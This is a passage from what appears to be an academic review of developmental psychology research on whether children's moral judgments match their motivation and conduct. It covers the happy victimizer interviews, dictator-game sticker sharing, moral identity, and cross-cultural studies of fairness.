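Turiel and Smetana's simpler questions show that children have some moral concepts by three or four. Kohlberg's interview measures the later ability to weigh moral considerations against each other and defend the result, so it can't show when children first acquire moral concepts.

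### Does judgment predict conduct?

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one test, children graded their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. Children who were honest in one situation were often dishonest in another, and correlations between different kinds of test were only around .2. Scores on tests of moral knowledge were only weakly related to cheating.

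Roger Burton reanalyzed the data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency toward honesty, so the many psychologists who concluded that there is no such general trait went too far. A single chance to cheat is a poor measure of a child's honesty, because a child who knows the answers has no need to cheat. Kohlberg could also reply that the knowledge tests measured whether children knew the accepted rules, not whether they understood them.

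By 1980 there were enough studies of moral reasoning to test that reply. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 of them in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), covering delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He found that overall they supported a link between reasoning and conduct, but with qualifications in every area. In 10 of 15 studies of delinquency, for instance, the delinquents reasoned at a lower stage than other adolescents.

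Wu and Liu (2014), in *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior*, combined 50 studies with 16,738 participants. Moral reasoning correlated .24 with ethical behavior and −.19 with immoral behavior. The link is weak enough that many good reasoners still behave badly. If half of all people behave well in some situation, a correlation of .24 means that about 62% of those who reason better than average would behave well, compared with 38% of the rest.

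Juvenile delinquents differ more from other adolescents. Across 50 comparisons with 4,814 participants, they scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral reasoning, a large gap. The gap was larger for delinquents in institutions (0.82) than for those outside them (0.52). Life in an institution may hold back moral reasoning, and courts may be more likely to lock up teenagers who justify themselves badly. So part of the gap may result from delinquency or its punishment rather than cause delinquency.

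These correlations are evidence against a strong reading of Plato's claim, on which anyone who really knows the good will do it. They are compatible with a weaker reading, on which understanding always brings some motivation but temptation or poor self-control can defeat it. They also don't show that understanding produces motivation, since intelligence or a good upbringing could improve both reasoning and conduct.

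### Moral judgment and aggression in young children

Most of the studies of moral reasoning concern adolescents and adults. Tan and colleagues found few links between judging well and acting well in preschoolers. Jambon and Smetana looked for a more specific link between children's ability to tell moral rules from conventional ones and their aggression.

Jambon and Smetana (2017), in *Individual Differences in Prototypical Moral and Conventional Judgments*, tested how sharply 101 children aged four to six distinguished between moral and conventional violations, and asked their teachers about two kinds of aggression. Proactive aggression is deliberate, such as pushing a child off a swing to get a turn. Children who showed more of it distinguished less sharply between the violations. Reactive aggression is an angry response to a provocation, and children who showed more of it distinguished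 more sharply. It seems a child can understand well why hitting is wrong and still hit when angry.

The researchers then studied 135 children aged four to seven and took into account callous-unemotional traits, a lasting pattern of little guilt or empathy and shallow feeling. Smetana reports in *Aggression and Morality* that children who had trouble telling moral from conventional violations were more aggressive, and became more so relative to other children over the next nine months, but only if they also had these traits. Among children capable of empathy and concern, the ability to make the distinction didn't predict aggression.

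One explanation is that concern and understanding can each restrain a child. A child who feels for others may not need a clear concept of wrong to keep from hurting them, while a child who feels little for others may depend on one. If so, moral concepts and concern can vary separately even at this age, and a concept can affect conduct without much concern behind it. But the evidence for this is thin. The result appeared in teachers' ratings of aggression but not in parents', and the teachers also rated the callous-unemotional traits. A teacher who sees a child as cold may be more likely to see the same child as aggressive.

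### Moral identity

After his review, Blasi proposed that some people act on their moral judgments and others don't because they differ in *moral identity*, the degree to which being a moral person is important to their sense of who they are. Suppose two students both judge that cheating is wrong. One sees honesty as part of who she is, while the other doesn't think of honesty as especially important to him. Blasi expected the first student to act on her judgment more reliably because she would want to be consistent with herself.

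Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found a correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behavior. The correlation was about the same for helping others as for avoiding harm. Moral identity therefore predicts behavior about as weakly as moral reasoning does, although some psychologists had expected it to be the best predictor available.

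This result is more disappointing given how researchers measure moral identity. The most common questionnaire lists nine traits, such as caring, fair and honest, and asks people how strongly they want to have them, which is close to asking whether they are morally motivated. More than half of the studies also relied on people's own reports of their behavior, and people who like to think of themselves as good may exaggerate both how much they want these traits and how well they behave. But exaggeration can't explain the whole correlation, which was still .21 when someone else observed or reported the behavior.

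Moral identity may also affect conduct partly through emotion. Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019), in *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, found that people with a stronger moral identity also report stronger moral emotions. The correlation was .38 for general emotional tendencies and .24 for emotions at a particular moment. This fits Blasi's idea that such people feel bad when they betray their standards, but it may also mean people who feel strongly about morality come to see themselves as moral.

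Moral identity can't be what first joins moral concepts to motivation, because psychologists generally think that it forms in adolescence. Hertz and Krettenauer left out studies of children under 12 for that reason. Younger children do see themselves as helpful or unhelpful, but this simpler self-image doesn't reliably predict their behavior. In *Multidimensional profiles of Head Start preschoolers' moral self-concept*, aggression rose over time among preschoolers who fit a "comforting" profile and fell among those who fit a "helpful aggressor" profile, the opposite of what Blasi's proposal would suggest.

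### Are judgments themselves motivated?

Blasi's proposal, like Kohlberg's theory, separates moral judgment from the motive to act on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation*, a theoretical paper without new data, rejects that separation and argues that judging is itself a motivated activity. In Kaplan's account, self-interest and a sense of duty shape judgments as they shape actions, sometimes in conflict and sometimes together. Self-interest makes people notice some features of a situation and overlook others, so what they stand to lose by helping may affect whether they think they ought to help.

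Kaplan's main example is an experiment that McNamee published in 1977. Participants met someone in distress, whom they could help only by disrupting the study. Although 57% didn't help, 72% said in a later interview that helping was right, so at least 29% failed to do what they later called right. People at higher stages of moral reasoning were more likely to help, and Kohlberg took this to mean that judgment and action become more consistent as reasoning develops. Kaplan sees no inconsistency. In Kaplan's view, the people who didn't help judged at that moment that it was right not to, and they judged differently in the interview, where the situation was different.

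Some of this is plausible. A person in a hurry can easily decide that a stranger doesn't need help. Interviews also mostly capture what children say about other people's actions when they have no stake in them, which Piaget distinguished from the moral thinking that guides their own conduct.

But Kaplan infers what McNamee's participants thought from what they did. If every action counts as proof of a matching judgment, nobody can act against their own judgment, and the boy who takes another child's toy must think at that moment that taking it is right. This reasoning shares a drawback with the internalist's reply to the amoralist, since both make judgment and motivation inseparable by definition. It also misdescribes the familiar experience of walking on while thinking that one ought to stop.

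Researchers could test a weaker version of the claim by asking people for a verdict before and after they learn what they would have to give up to help. If their verdicts changed, then motives would influence moral judgments. A person could still have a moral judgment without the motivation to act on it, since influence doesn't make the two the same thing. A preschooler who is asked about hitting in a story has nothing to gain from either answer, so the interview is a fairly clean test of whether he has the concept. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what he will think when hitting could get him a toy he wants.

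## Interviews about how wrongdoers feel: the happy victimizer finding

Psychologists ask preschoolers how a child who has just done something wrong will feel, because it is hard to ask them directly how much they care about right and wrong. Many four-year-olds answer that the wrongdoer will feel good. If the child also says that the act was wrong, researchers call this the *happy victimizer* response. If the answer about feelings shows whether moral rules matter to the child, researchers can measure moral judgment and moral motivation in the same interview.

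### The 1988 experiments

Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian published the first systematic study in 1988. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes the study's procedure. Children aged 4, 6 and 8 looked at pictures and heard about a child who is thinking of taking another child's sweets while the owner is away. The interviewer, who never used the word "stealing", asked whether the child was allowed to take them, to check that the listener knew the rule. The child in the story then either took the sweets or left them alone, depending on the version, and the interviewer asked how that child felt. A second story worked the same way with chestnuts, so each listener heard about one theft and one resisted temptation.

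Of the four-year-olds, 74% expected the thief to feel good, compared with 40% of the six-year-olds and 10% of the eight-year-olds. Yet children of all ages said the theft was wrong. Those who expected the thief to feel good explained that he had got what he wanted.

Nunner-Winkler and Sodian then ran two more experiments with four- and five-year-olds. The children still expected the wrongdoer to feel good when he gained nothing except the pleasure of annoying someone, and when the wrong was pushing a child off a swing rather than telling a lie. But they expected a bystander who saw someone get hurt to feel sorry for the victim. So they knew that another person's pain can make people feel bad, but didn't expect it to trouble someone who had wanted to cause it.

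A long-term study in Munich, which began with about 200 three- and four-year-olds, showed the same change as the children grew up. Jambon, Colasante and Malti (2021) report in *A Longitudinal Investigation of the Happy Victimizer Tendency in Childhood* that the proportion who expected a wrongdoer to feel good fell from 76% at age 4 to 23% at age 8. It didn't fall in the same way for a character who merely refused to share, probably because children see sharing as less of a duty than not stealing.

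The figures for the youngest children are less reliable than they look. In 1988 the researchers couldn't reliably classify 25–45% of the four-year-olds' answers to each story. Children's answers about a fictional thief also may not show how they would expect to feel in the thief's place, since they may just know that thieves are often pleased with themselves. In studies that asked children how they themselves would feel, 42–65% of four- and five-year-olds expected to feel good, compared with 17–26% of six-year-olds and 3–6% of seven- to nine-year-olds.

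### The two-step theory

Nunner-Winkler's explanation is that children acquire morality in two steps. They first learn which acts are wrong and why, and only later become willing to follow moral rules when doing so means giving up something they want (Beißert and Hasselhorn, 2016, *Individual Differences in Moral Development*). According to Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol (2008), in *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon*, the idea is that young children know moral norms as information but don't yet feel bound by them. A person who feels bound by a rule feels bad about breaking it, so a child who expects to feel fine after a theft presumably doesn't yet feel bound by the rule against stealing.

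In *Prozesse moralischen Lernens und Entlernens* ("Processes of moral learning and unlearning"), Nunner-Winkler (2009) rejects the classical view that morality develops in a single process. She thereby denies that moral concepts and moral motivation appear at the same age, but leaves open whether they have a shared source.

Nunner-Winkler and Sodian object to the common presentation of the theory as a claim about motivation only. They say they first discussed their results in terms of what children understand about emotions and desires. In their view, a young child's answer may reflect an immature understanding of emotion, which may also affect what the child does in a real conflict. This is reasonable, but it makes the interview harder to interpret, because a four-year-old's expectation that the thief will feel good could reflect either weak moral motivation or an immature understanding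 of emotion.

### What children understand about feelings

The strongest evidence that understanding matters comes from children younger than those Nunner-Winkler and Sodian interviewed. *Children's changing understanding of wicked desires* (Yuill, Perner and colleagues, 1995) used stories about a boy who wants to hit another boy on the head with a ball, and does. Of twelve three-year-olds, six mostly said that the thrower felt sad, without mentioning anything like guilt. At ages five and seven, ten of twelve mostly said he felt happy because he had done what he wanted. All twelve ten-year-olds mentioned guilt, regret or something similar. One said that "his plan went as he wanted but he knows he did wrong".

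Yuill and colleagues argue that many three-year-olds think a bad event makes everyone involved sad, whatever they wanted. Five-year-olds have learned that feelings depend on a person's own desires, so their "happy" answer shows progress in understanding people. The groups were small, but the result is a problem for treating the answer as a direct measure of moral motivation, because three-year-olds would then be more morally motivated than seven-year-olds.

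In another experiment, the researchers varied the question they asked just before the one about feelings. They asked some five-year-olds whether the boy had done a good thing or a bad thing, and others whether he had got what he wanted. Of the 16 children asked about good and bad, 8 then mostly said that he felt sad, compared with none of the 16 asked about what he wanted. A single question is very unlikely to have given these children a moral motive they had lacked before. More likely, they could think of reasons for the boy to feel happy or sad, and mentioned whichever they had just been thinking about. But this explanation probably doesn't apply to the youngest children in 1988. They had to say whether taking the sweets was allowed before they heard about the theft, and most still expected the thief to feel good.

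Many young children may also have trouble understanding that someone can feel two things at once. William Arsenio and Rita Kramer asked children whether the wrongdoer might feel anything else. With enough prompting, 66% of six-year-olds and 88% of eight-year-olds added an opposite feeling, such as sadness or remorse. So the figure of 40% at age 6 probably overstates how many children that age can't imagine a thief feeling bad. Most four-year-olds, however, kept saying that he felt good, even after the interviewer pointed out how sad the victim was.

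Bryan Sokol links the change to children's ideas about choice. A young child may think the thief's desire simply led to the theft, while an older child sees that the thief could have decided against it and has something to regret. In Sokol's studies, children who understood that two people can interpret the same thing differently also tended to expect mixed feelings. General intelligence seems to matter less. Beißert and Hasselhorn gave 129 children aged six to eight a nonverbal reasoning test and found no link with their moral motivation scores, which combined the feeling a child expected with the reason for it.

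### Control and care

Researchers mostly favor one of two explanations for the response. The *control* explanation is that the stolen sweets capture the child's attention and young children can't hold back the first answer that comes to mind. The *care* explanation is that children who expect to feel good give little weight to what happens to the victim.

Gummerum, López-Pérez and colleagues (2015), in *Children's Moral Emotion Attribution in the Happy Victimizer Task*, tested the control explanation by slowing children down. They told 93 British children aged four to seven about a child who steals chocolate, one who pushes another off a swing, and one who won't share pencils. The children showed how the wrongdoer felt by pointing to one of five faces, from very sad to very happy. One group pointed straight away, a second first threw a balloon into the air and waited for it to land, and a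 third pointed with a paper arrow, which is unfamiliar enough to make a child pause. The average answer was slightly positive in the first group but negative in the other two.

As with the question about good and bad, a few seconds of waiting is unlikely to have given the children a new motive, so the quick answers must understate what some of them think about wrongdoing. But the delay may also have given them time to work out what the adult wanted to hear. Gummerum and colleagues then tested 40 Spanish four-year-olds, and waiting again made their answers more negative. These children expected bad feelings on average even without the wait, so the happy victimizer response may not be typical of four-year-olds everywhere.

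Jambon and colleagues compared control and care in the same children. They interviewed 150 Canadian four-year-olds, and interviewed most of them again at ages 5 and 6. The children imagined stealing a candy bar from another child's bag and shoving a child aside to get the last lollipop, then said how they would feel and why. The researchers counted an answer as a happy victimizer response only if the child expected to feel good for a selfish reason, such as loving chocolate, and didn't also expect to feel bad for the victim. At age 4, 58% of the children gave at least one such answer, and by age 6 about a third did.

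Caregivers had rated each child's sympathy, which corresponds to empathic concern, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response. Children with more sympathy gave fewer happy victimizer responses at age 4 (a correlation of −.21), but their responses didn't decline any faster afterwards. Children with more inhibitory control answered like the others at age 4 but stopped giving happy victimizer responses sooner (−.17).

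These links are weak, and the one with inhibitory control is barely distinguishable from zero. Inhibitory control may also help older children hide an answer that adults would dislike, since other research links it to lying to cover up a misdeed. But the result for sympathy suggests that the four-year-olds' answers partly reflect how much they care about others. It is also some evidence against treating the two steps as stages that every child goes through. At age 4, 42% of the children who gave a usable answer didn't expect to feel good in either story. Many children may therefore have some moral motivation by the age at which interviews can first detect moral concepts.

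The study can't show whether the same experiences produce both children's moral judgments and the feelings they expect wrongdoers to have. Jambon and colleagues note that nobody knows how far the two develop together, and that surprisingly little research has examined how families or playmates influence those expectations.

### Expecting a feeling and having a motive

Critics can object that predicting a feeling is different from having or lacking a motive. A boy might say that a thief feels happy and still be miserable after stealing something himself. Observers see signs of guilt in toddlers, years before most children predict it in an interview. Krettenauer and colleagues add that the guilt a child feels can make the child act without reflection. Guilt that a child only expects can guide only a decision the child stops to think about.

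Adults mispredict their feelings too. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko describe experiments in which people expected to feel guilty after cheating, but those who cheated were in a better mood afterward than those who hadn't. By that standard, the four-year-olds' prediction that a wrongdoer will feel happy is fairly accurate.

Defenders of the interview point to its link with behavior. Tina Malti and Tobias Krettenauer combined 42 studies of people aged 4 to 20. Those who expected wrongdoers to feel bad behaved somewhat better, and the link was about as strong in young children as in adolescents. The correlation was about .20 in size for antisocial behavior and weaker for helping and sharing. Antisocial behavior was more strongly related to how people expected to feel themselves than to how they expected someone else to feel. *Children's Sympathy, Guilt, and Moral Reasoning in Helping, Cooperation,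 and Sharing* (2016) followed children for six years and found that sympathy and expected guilt or sadness were both associated with the development of sharing.

So what children expect to feel is related to how they behave. But moral reasoning predicted immoral behavior about equally well in the studies that Wu and Liu combined, with a correlation of −.19. The comparison is rough because the samples and kinds of behavior differed, but it gives little support to the idea that questions about feelings measure a motive that questions about right and wrong miss.

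A child may also expect a thief to feel bad for nonmoral reasons, such as fear of getting caught. Yuill and colleagues point out that the 1988 study counted fear of punishment as a moral answer, which they chose not to do. Some of the change between ages 4 and 8 might therefore be a growing expectation of punishment. Later researchers usually ask children to explain the feeling, and give the highest score for moral motivation only when the explanation mentions fairness or the victim.

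Sengsavang and colleagues, including Krettenauer, interviewed children about their motives directly. The children gave more self-interested reasons for avoiding harm than for helping, and they cited rules about twice as often when explaining why they would avoid harm. On average, they mentioned other people's needs and feelings on about two of the five questions about helping and sharing, but on 1.3 of the five about avoiding harm. Internal reasons became more common with age.

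Stealing and pushing, the usual subjects of happy victimizer stories, are the acts that children most often say they avoid for external reasons. This fits Nunner-Winkler's view that the rules against them come to matter gradually. But children with no moral motivation should seldom mention the victim, and these children often did. The averages cover ages 4 to 12, so they may describe the youngest children poorly. The wording of the questions also encouraged children to mention the victim, because a question such as "Why would you not want to make other children angry?" presupposes that the child doesn't want to.

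Sengsavang and colleagues distinguish such explicit motives, which children can put into words and which develop through talk, from implicit ones, which form earlier and guide spontaneous behavior. If they are right, the second step may consist largely of children becoming able to recognize a motive that some of them already have and consider it when deciding what to do. Parents may play a part, since children who described warmer relationships with their parents gave more reasons about other people's needs. For evidence that moral understanding and motivation share a source, researchers would also have to show that such relationships improve children's understanding of right and wrong.

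### Adolescents and adults

*Happy-Victimizing in Adolescence and Adulthood* (Heinrichs, Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that older people also give the happy victimizer response, although hardly any adult should if children complete the second step by about age eight. In one study, nearly 5,000 German students imagined promising to hold a bicycle for a buyer who had gone to fetch the money, and then getting a higher offer from someone else. Among ninth graders, 27% said they would sell to the second customer and feel good about it, a larger share than among fourth graders. In another study, 331 Swiss 14-year-olds read about a customer who keeps ten francs too much in change, and 10.9% said both that this was wrong and that the customer would feel good.

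Nunner-Winkler and Sodian reply that many of these cases aren't happy victimizers in the strict sense. Nobody asked the students in the bicycle study whether breaking the promise was wrong, and someone who sees nothing wrong with an act has no reason to feel bad about it. They estimate that up to 10% of adults show the strict pattern, and suggest that these adults may be at risk of antisocial behavior.

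When adults can choose mixed feelings, the strict pattern nearly disappears. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko gave 285 student teachers in Leipzig similar stories. Only 2.2% judged the act wrong and expected the person to feel purely good, while 42.5% judged it wrong and expected both good and bad feelings. In the story about the change, students who gave either answer rated honesty as more important to them than the other students did. About half of those other students thought it was fine to keep the money, so their lower ratings are no surprise, and the difference may not contradict the idea that expecting to enjoy a wrong act is a sign of weak moral motivation.

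Answers also vary a great deal from story to story. In a study of business and economics students, between 31% and 49% gave the happy victimizer response, or something like it, depending on the story, and a student's answer to one story only weakly predicted their answer to another. One would expect this variation if values are context-dependent influences on decisions, as shard theory proposes, but also if adults simply have different views about promises, employers and shopkeepers.

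The Munich study is a more serious problem for the two-step theory because it followed the same people into adulthood. At 18 and 23, participants answered questions such as whether they would break a promise to a customer and how they would feel afterwards. The researchers rated moral motivation as low in 25.6% of them at 18 and 18.3% at 23. Children who had scored higher on moral motivation at age 9 tended to score slightly lower at 18, with a correlation of −.21.

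Nunner-Winkler and Sodian offer two explanations. The first is that the researchers used a different measure at the later ages. The second is that differences between young children may mostly reflect how quickly their social understanding develops, while differences between adolescents reflect what they value. The second explanation is plausible, but accepting it means accepting much of the critics' argument. If the childhood interview mainly measures how quickly children come to understand feelings, its results are weak evidence that most four-year-olds lack moral motivation.

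The follow-up gives better evidence that moral motivation can weaken after childhood. Among participants who identified strongly with their own gender, more men than women had low moral motivation, and more men had lost some of it between the ages of 9 and 23. The participants' stereotypes of men included being assertive, shrewd and unwilling to admit weakness. The men whose motivation had declined presumably still knew at 23 that breaking a promise is wrong, but this seems to have mattered less to them than it once had.

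## Experiments with something at stake: children who endorse fair sharing and keep the stickers

A four-year-old asked how a thief will feel has nothing to lose by either answer. In a sharing experiment, the child owns something worth keeping and can give some of it away, so researchers can compare what children call fair with what they give up. Most of these experiments use the *dictator game*, borrowed from economics, in which one player receives money, or stickers or candy in children's versions, and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say.

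### Four stickers at the Boston Museum of Science

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, tested 102 children aged three to eight, who each received four scented stickers in their favorite color. The researchers told 58 of the children that they could put any number of stickers in an envelope for another child, who would come to the museum later. They asked the other 44 how many they *should* share if they had the chance. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they would share. The averages, out of four stickers, were:

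| Age | Said they should share | Predicted they would share | Actually shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

At every age, children said they should give about half, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to doing it. Each column describes different children, so the table can't show how many fell short of their own standard. Only 11 of the three- and four-year-olds had real stickers to share. The gap between what children said and what they did seems to close with age, but this change was not statistically significant (p = .11).

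After sharing their own stickers, the 58 children saw an envelope that an earlier child had supposedly left for them, and said how many stickers that child should have put in it. Of the three- and four-year-olds, 70% had given less than they thought the other child should have given them, compared with 24% of the seven- and eight-year-olds. But a child who wants stickers has a reason to say that others should be generous to him, and some of the youngest explained their answer by saying that they wanted stickers.

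Lee and Song (2022), in *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, avoided this problem by asking how many stickers another child should share with a stranger. They tested 64 three- and four-year-olds in and around Seoul. Those who had first heard an ordinary story gave away an average of 1.75 of their seven stickers but thought 4.42 would be a fair number for the other child to give. So the gap between what children this age call fair and what they give also appears in another country, when they have nothing to gain from their answer about fairness.

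Smith and colleagues tested whether young children apply a laxer standard to themselves than to others. They probably don't, since the children said that they too should share about half. Expecting others to be stingy doesn't explain why they kept their stickers either. The youngest guessed that the earlier child had left them an average of 2.82 of four stickers, though this may have been wishful thinking.

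### Weak self-control

Weak self-control doesn't seem to explain why young children endorse fair sharing but keep the stickers. Smith and colleagues gave two tests of inhibitory control to the children who had stickers to share. In one, the child had to say "night" on seeing a sun and "day" on seeing a moon. In the other, the child had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. Children who did better on the sun-and-moon test shared somewhat more (a correlation of .26), but only because they were older. Scores on the bear-and-dragon test were unrelated to sharing.

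The predictions in the second study also count against this explanation. If children mean to be fair and then give in at the last moment, they should predict that they will share equally. The younger children instead predicted, correctly, that they would give less than half. Smith and colleagues conclude that these children had no intention of following the norm. This goes a little too far, because people can foresee their own weakness, as when a smoker predicts that she will smoke tomorrow but wishes that she wouldn't.

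Lee and Song tried to change children's self-control directly. Half of the children heard a story about a child who longs to eat some candy but sits in front of it and waits because his mother told him to. The other half heard a version in which he leaves the candy and plays with LEGO. Children who heard about the waiting gave away 3.03 stickers on average, compared with 1.75 in the other group. The two groups had similar ideas of what was fair and reported similar moods.

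The 72-second story may have prompted children to use self-control they already had, since it can't have given them much more in that time. But it also showed a child putting a rule before a treat, so it may have made the children take rules more seriously, which is close to the explanation Smith and colleagues prefer. Lee and Song's experiment can't separate these possibilities.

Other evidence on the role of self-control is mixed. In an earlier experiment that Lee and Song describe, six- to nine-year-olds shared less after a task that tired their self-control. If children must hold back greed to be fair, hurrying them should make them greedier, but *Time pressure increases children’s aversion to advantageous inequity* reports that hurried children in one Canadian community were more averse to having more than a peer. Smith and colleagues add that older children share more even when they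 give up nothing by sharing. Self-control probably helps children act on a norm, but it can't explain the whole change with age.

### The weight of a norm

Smith and colleagues conclude that children's idea of a fair split hardly changes between ages three and eight, but that they give it more weight against their own desires as they get older. Their main evidence is the reasons children gave. When three- and four-year-olds explained what they should share, 90% of the reasons the researchers could classify were about fairness or kindness. When they explained what they had actually shared, only 20% were, and the rest were about what the child wanted. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, the figures were 82% and 81%.

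The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether the link between two things disappears once a third is taken into account. Older children shared more, but age no longer predicted sharing once the type of reason was included. The type of reason predicted how many stickers children shared almost perfectly, with a standardized coefficient of .96.

The children's reasons closely matched how they shared, but they gave those reasons only afterwards, so they may have been describing the choice rather than what led to it. A child who has just kept all four stickers will naturally say that she wanted them, and one who has just split them will say that now it's equal. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. To establish cause, researchers would have to get some children to think about fairness before sharing and see whether they give more than the others.

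Lee and Song's experiment included a simple version of that test. They told half of the children to share as many stickers as they *wanted* and the other half to share as many as they *should*. The two groups gave almost the same amount, 2.37 and 2.41 stickers. In the earlier research with six- to nine-year-olds, children told to share as they should did give more. This is consistent with the norm influencing children more as they get older, although the comparison is between separate experiments.

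Ongley, Nola and Malti (2014), in *Children's giving*, asked 160 Canadian children aged four and eight how they would feel after refusing to share a cupcake or help a classmate, and why. Later, in a separate task, the children could donate stickers to poor children while the experimenter was out of the room. The four-year-olds donated 27% of their stickers and the eight-year-olds 53%. Children who explained their feelings by referring to fairness or the other child's needs donated somewhat more, after allowing for age. But hardly any four-year-olds gave such reasons, so the result does little to explain why some of them donated and others didn't.

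### Counting

A child who wants to split six stickers equally also has to work out what half is. Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap*, tested whether this difficulty helps explain why children who endorse fair sharing don't always share equally. Children aged two and a half to five and a half divided toys between two puppets, or stickers between themselves and a puppet that was "very sad". The researchers then asked the children to put a certain number of toy ducks in a basket, to see whether they understood what counting is for.

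Older children split things equally more often, but this age difference was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for counting skill. When children divided their own stickers unequally, they favored the puppet in 42 cases and themselves in 39. If they had simply wanted to keep the stickers, they would probably have favored themselves far more often.

Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak (2021), in *Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors*, found a similar pattern in 85 children aged three to five. When they had ten stickers to share with a sad puppet, the children gave away 5.26 on average, but only 34% gave exactly five. Better counters came closer to an equal split, but they were no more accurate than the other children when a puppet needed five stickers to finish a puzzle. Counting skill therefore doesn't seem to help in every task that involves a number of objects.

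In *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers*, Nadia Chernyak, Paul Harris and Sara Cordes studied 316 children and found that those who counted better shared more fairly. Better counters might be more mature in other ways, but the relationship held after controlling for age, working memory and cognitive control. Five minutes of counting practice also made children's sharing fairer, which is direct evidence that some unequal splits come from poor counting.

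But counting can't explain much of the gap in Boston. Smith and colleagues used only four stickers so that the youngest children could recognize an even split without advanced counting. Children who miscount should also sometimes give too many and sometimes too few, whereas the youngest in Boston gave far too few. Of the 58 children who had stickers to share, 24 gave none, although giving one requires no arithmetic. The sad puppets probably made the children in the counting studies more willing to give, and counting skill then affected how accurately they shared.

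### Having more than someone else

*The developmental origins of fairness* (Blake, McAuliffe and Warneken, 2014) argues that children often care less about how much they get than about whether they get more than another child. In an experiment by Blake and McAuliffe, two children who didn't know each other sat face to face while an adult put candy on a tray for each. One of the children could pull one handle to accept the division or a second handle to reject it, which left both with nothing. Rejecting an unequal division is fair but, unlike giving away half of one's stickers, not generous.

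Children aged four to seven tended to reject a division that gave them one candy and another child four, but accepted the reverse. A child who only wanted candy would have accepted both divisions. Around age eight, children also began to reject the division that favored them, and said it wasn't fair. So by this age, some children will give up four candies to avoid an unfair advantage.

Whether children share also depends on how they get the goods. Three-year-olds often split a reward equally without being asked when they have to work together for it, but they accept unequal rewards when they have worked side by side on separate tasks. Blake and colleagues suggest that working together brings out children's sense of fairness in a way that a sudden gift doesn't. This would fit shard theory's picture of values that influence decisions only in some contexts. But the children may also think that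 a jointly earned reward belongs to both of them, in which case they give up nothing of their own by splitting it.

Kogut's *Knowing what I should, doing what I want* (2012) also examines how children feel about equal splits. Five- and six-year-olds knew the norm but preferred not to share. Seven- and eight-year-olds gave more, but were no happier after giving half than after giving less. Only the nine- and ten-year-olds felt better when the division was equal. The seven- and eight-year-olds may have felt bound by a norm they didn't enjoy following, which would be fairly pure moral motivation. They may also have wanted to look fair. Smith and colleagues doubt that reputation explains the whole change, since older children share more than younger ones even in private.

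### A gap in the group and a link in the individual

Psychologists in Munich found that children can depart from a norm even when they have no stickers of their own to lose. They showed 91 children aged four to six one puppet that gave more to a rich friend and another that gave more to a poor child who wasn't its friend. Most, 57 of 91, thought the puppet that favored the poor child had behaved better. But when 75 children later divided stickers between their rich friend and a poor child they didn't like to play with, they favored the friend in an average of 8.77 of 12 choices.

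Yet children who approved more of favoring a rich friend did so more often themselves (a correlation of .28). A group of children can therefore fall short of a norm on average while those who hold it more strongly follow it more. The link between views and behavior was clearest for spontaneous comments, such as protests while a puppet handed out stickers. It was weaker, and not statistically reliable, when the researchers asked which puppet had behaved better. This may be why Tan and colleagues, who asked preschoolers for explicit judgments, found few links with action. Favoring a friend isn't clearly a lapse, though, since many people think friends have a special claim on them.

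### Sharing in other societies

Much of this evidence comes from well-off families in a few countries. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes a study of three- and five-year-olds in seven cultures. In four of the cultures, children most often chose to keep everything. Selfishness declined with age in several cultures but not all.

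Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a 2026 study in which Dorsa Amir and colleagues compared more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities in Ecuador. The researchers also asked people in each place what they thought was right. Younger children everywhere mostly acted in their own interest. In middle childhood, their behavior moved closer to what local adults thought was right, especially about fairness and trust. With honesty, too, children often knew what was right before they did it consistently.

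But the adults didn't all want the same thing. Shuar children, in line with local norms, tried to avoid wasting candy even if the result was unequal. A researcher who counted every unequal split as a failure to act on a norm would misjudge these children, who may be doing what they think is right.

Giving doesn't always increase with age. In *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*, 179 children aged 3 to 18 in the Philippines decided whether to keep or share each of five candies. Their age and how much their own parents shared made little difference, but children gave more in camps where the adults gave more. This suggests that children learn how much to share from the people around them, though it doesn't show whether children in less generous camps have different ideas of what is fair or care less about being fair.

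### Whether a weak motive was there from the start

The sharing experiments show that children can know a norm for years before it has much effect on their behavior. In Boston, children endorsed equal sharing by age three or four but didn't come close to practicing it until seven or eight. If moral motivation means being moved strongly enough to give up half of one's stickers, children acquire the concept before the motivation.

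But a child who keeps the stickers may still have a weak motive to be fair, as may the boy who takes another child's toy. The youngest children in Boston gave away half a sticker on average, and the Canadian four-year-olds donated about a quarter of theirs with nobody in the room. Toddlers help adults without reward. But sympathy or a liking for joining in could explain all of this behavior, without any thought of fairness. The three-year-olds who split a jointly earned reward are better evidence of an early motive to be fair, if they felt they were giving something up.

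The experiments also reveal little about where children get the norm or the motivation to follow it. Blake and colleagues point out that 19-month-olds look longer when an adult gives two toys to one puppet than when each puppet gets one, which suggests that they expected an equal split. They conclude that children know something about fairness before they have any experience of sharing. If so, the concept begins without the experiences that might later teach a child to care about sharing. But an infant may expect equal splits without thinking that anyone *ought* to make them. A child could still learn that norm from quarrels over toys, and need many more quarrels before it outweighs the wish to keep a sticker.

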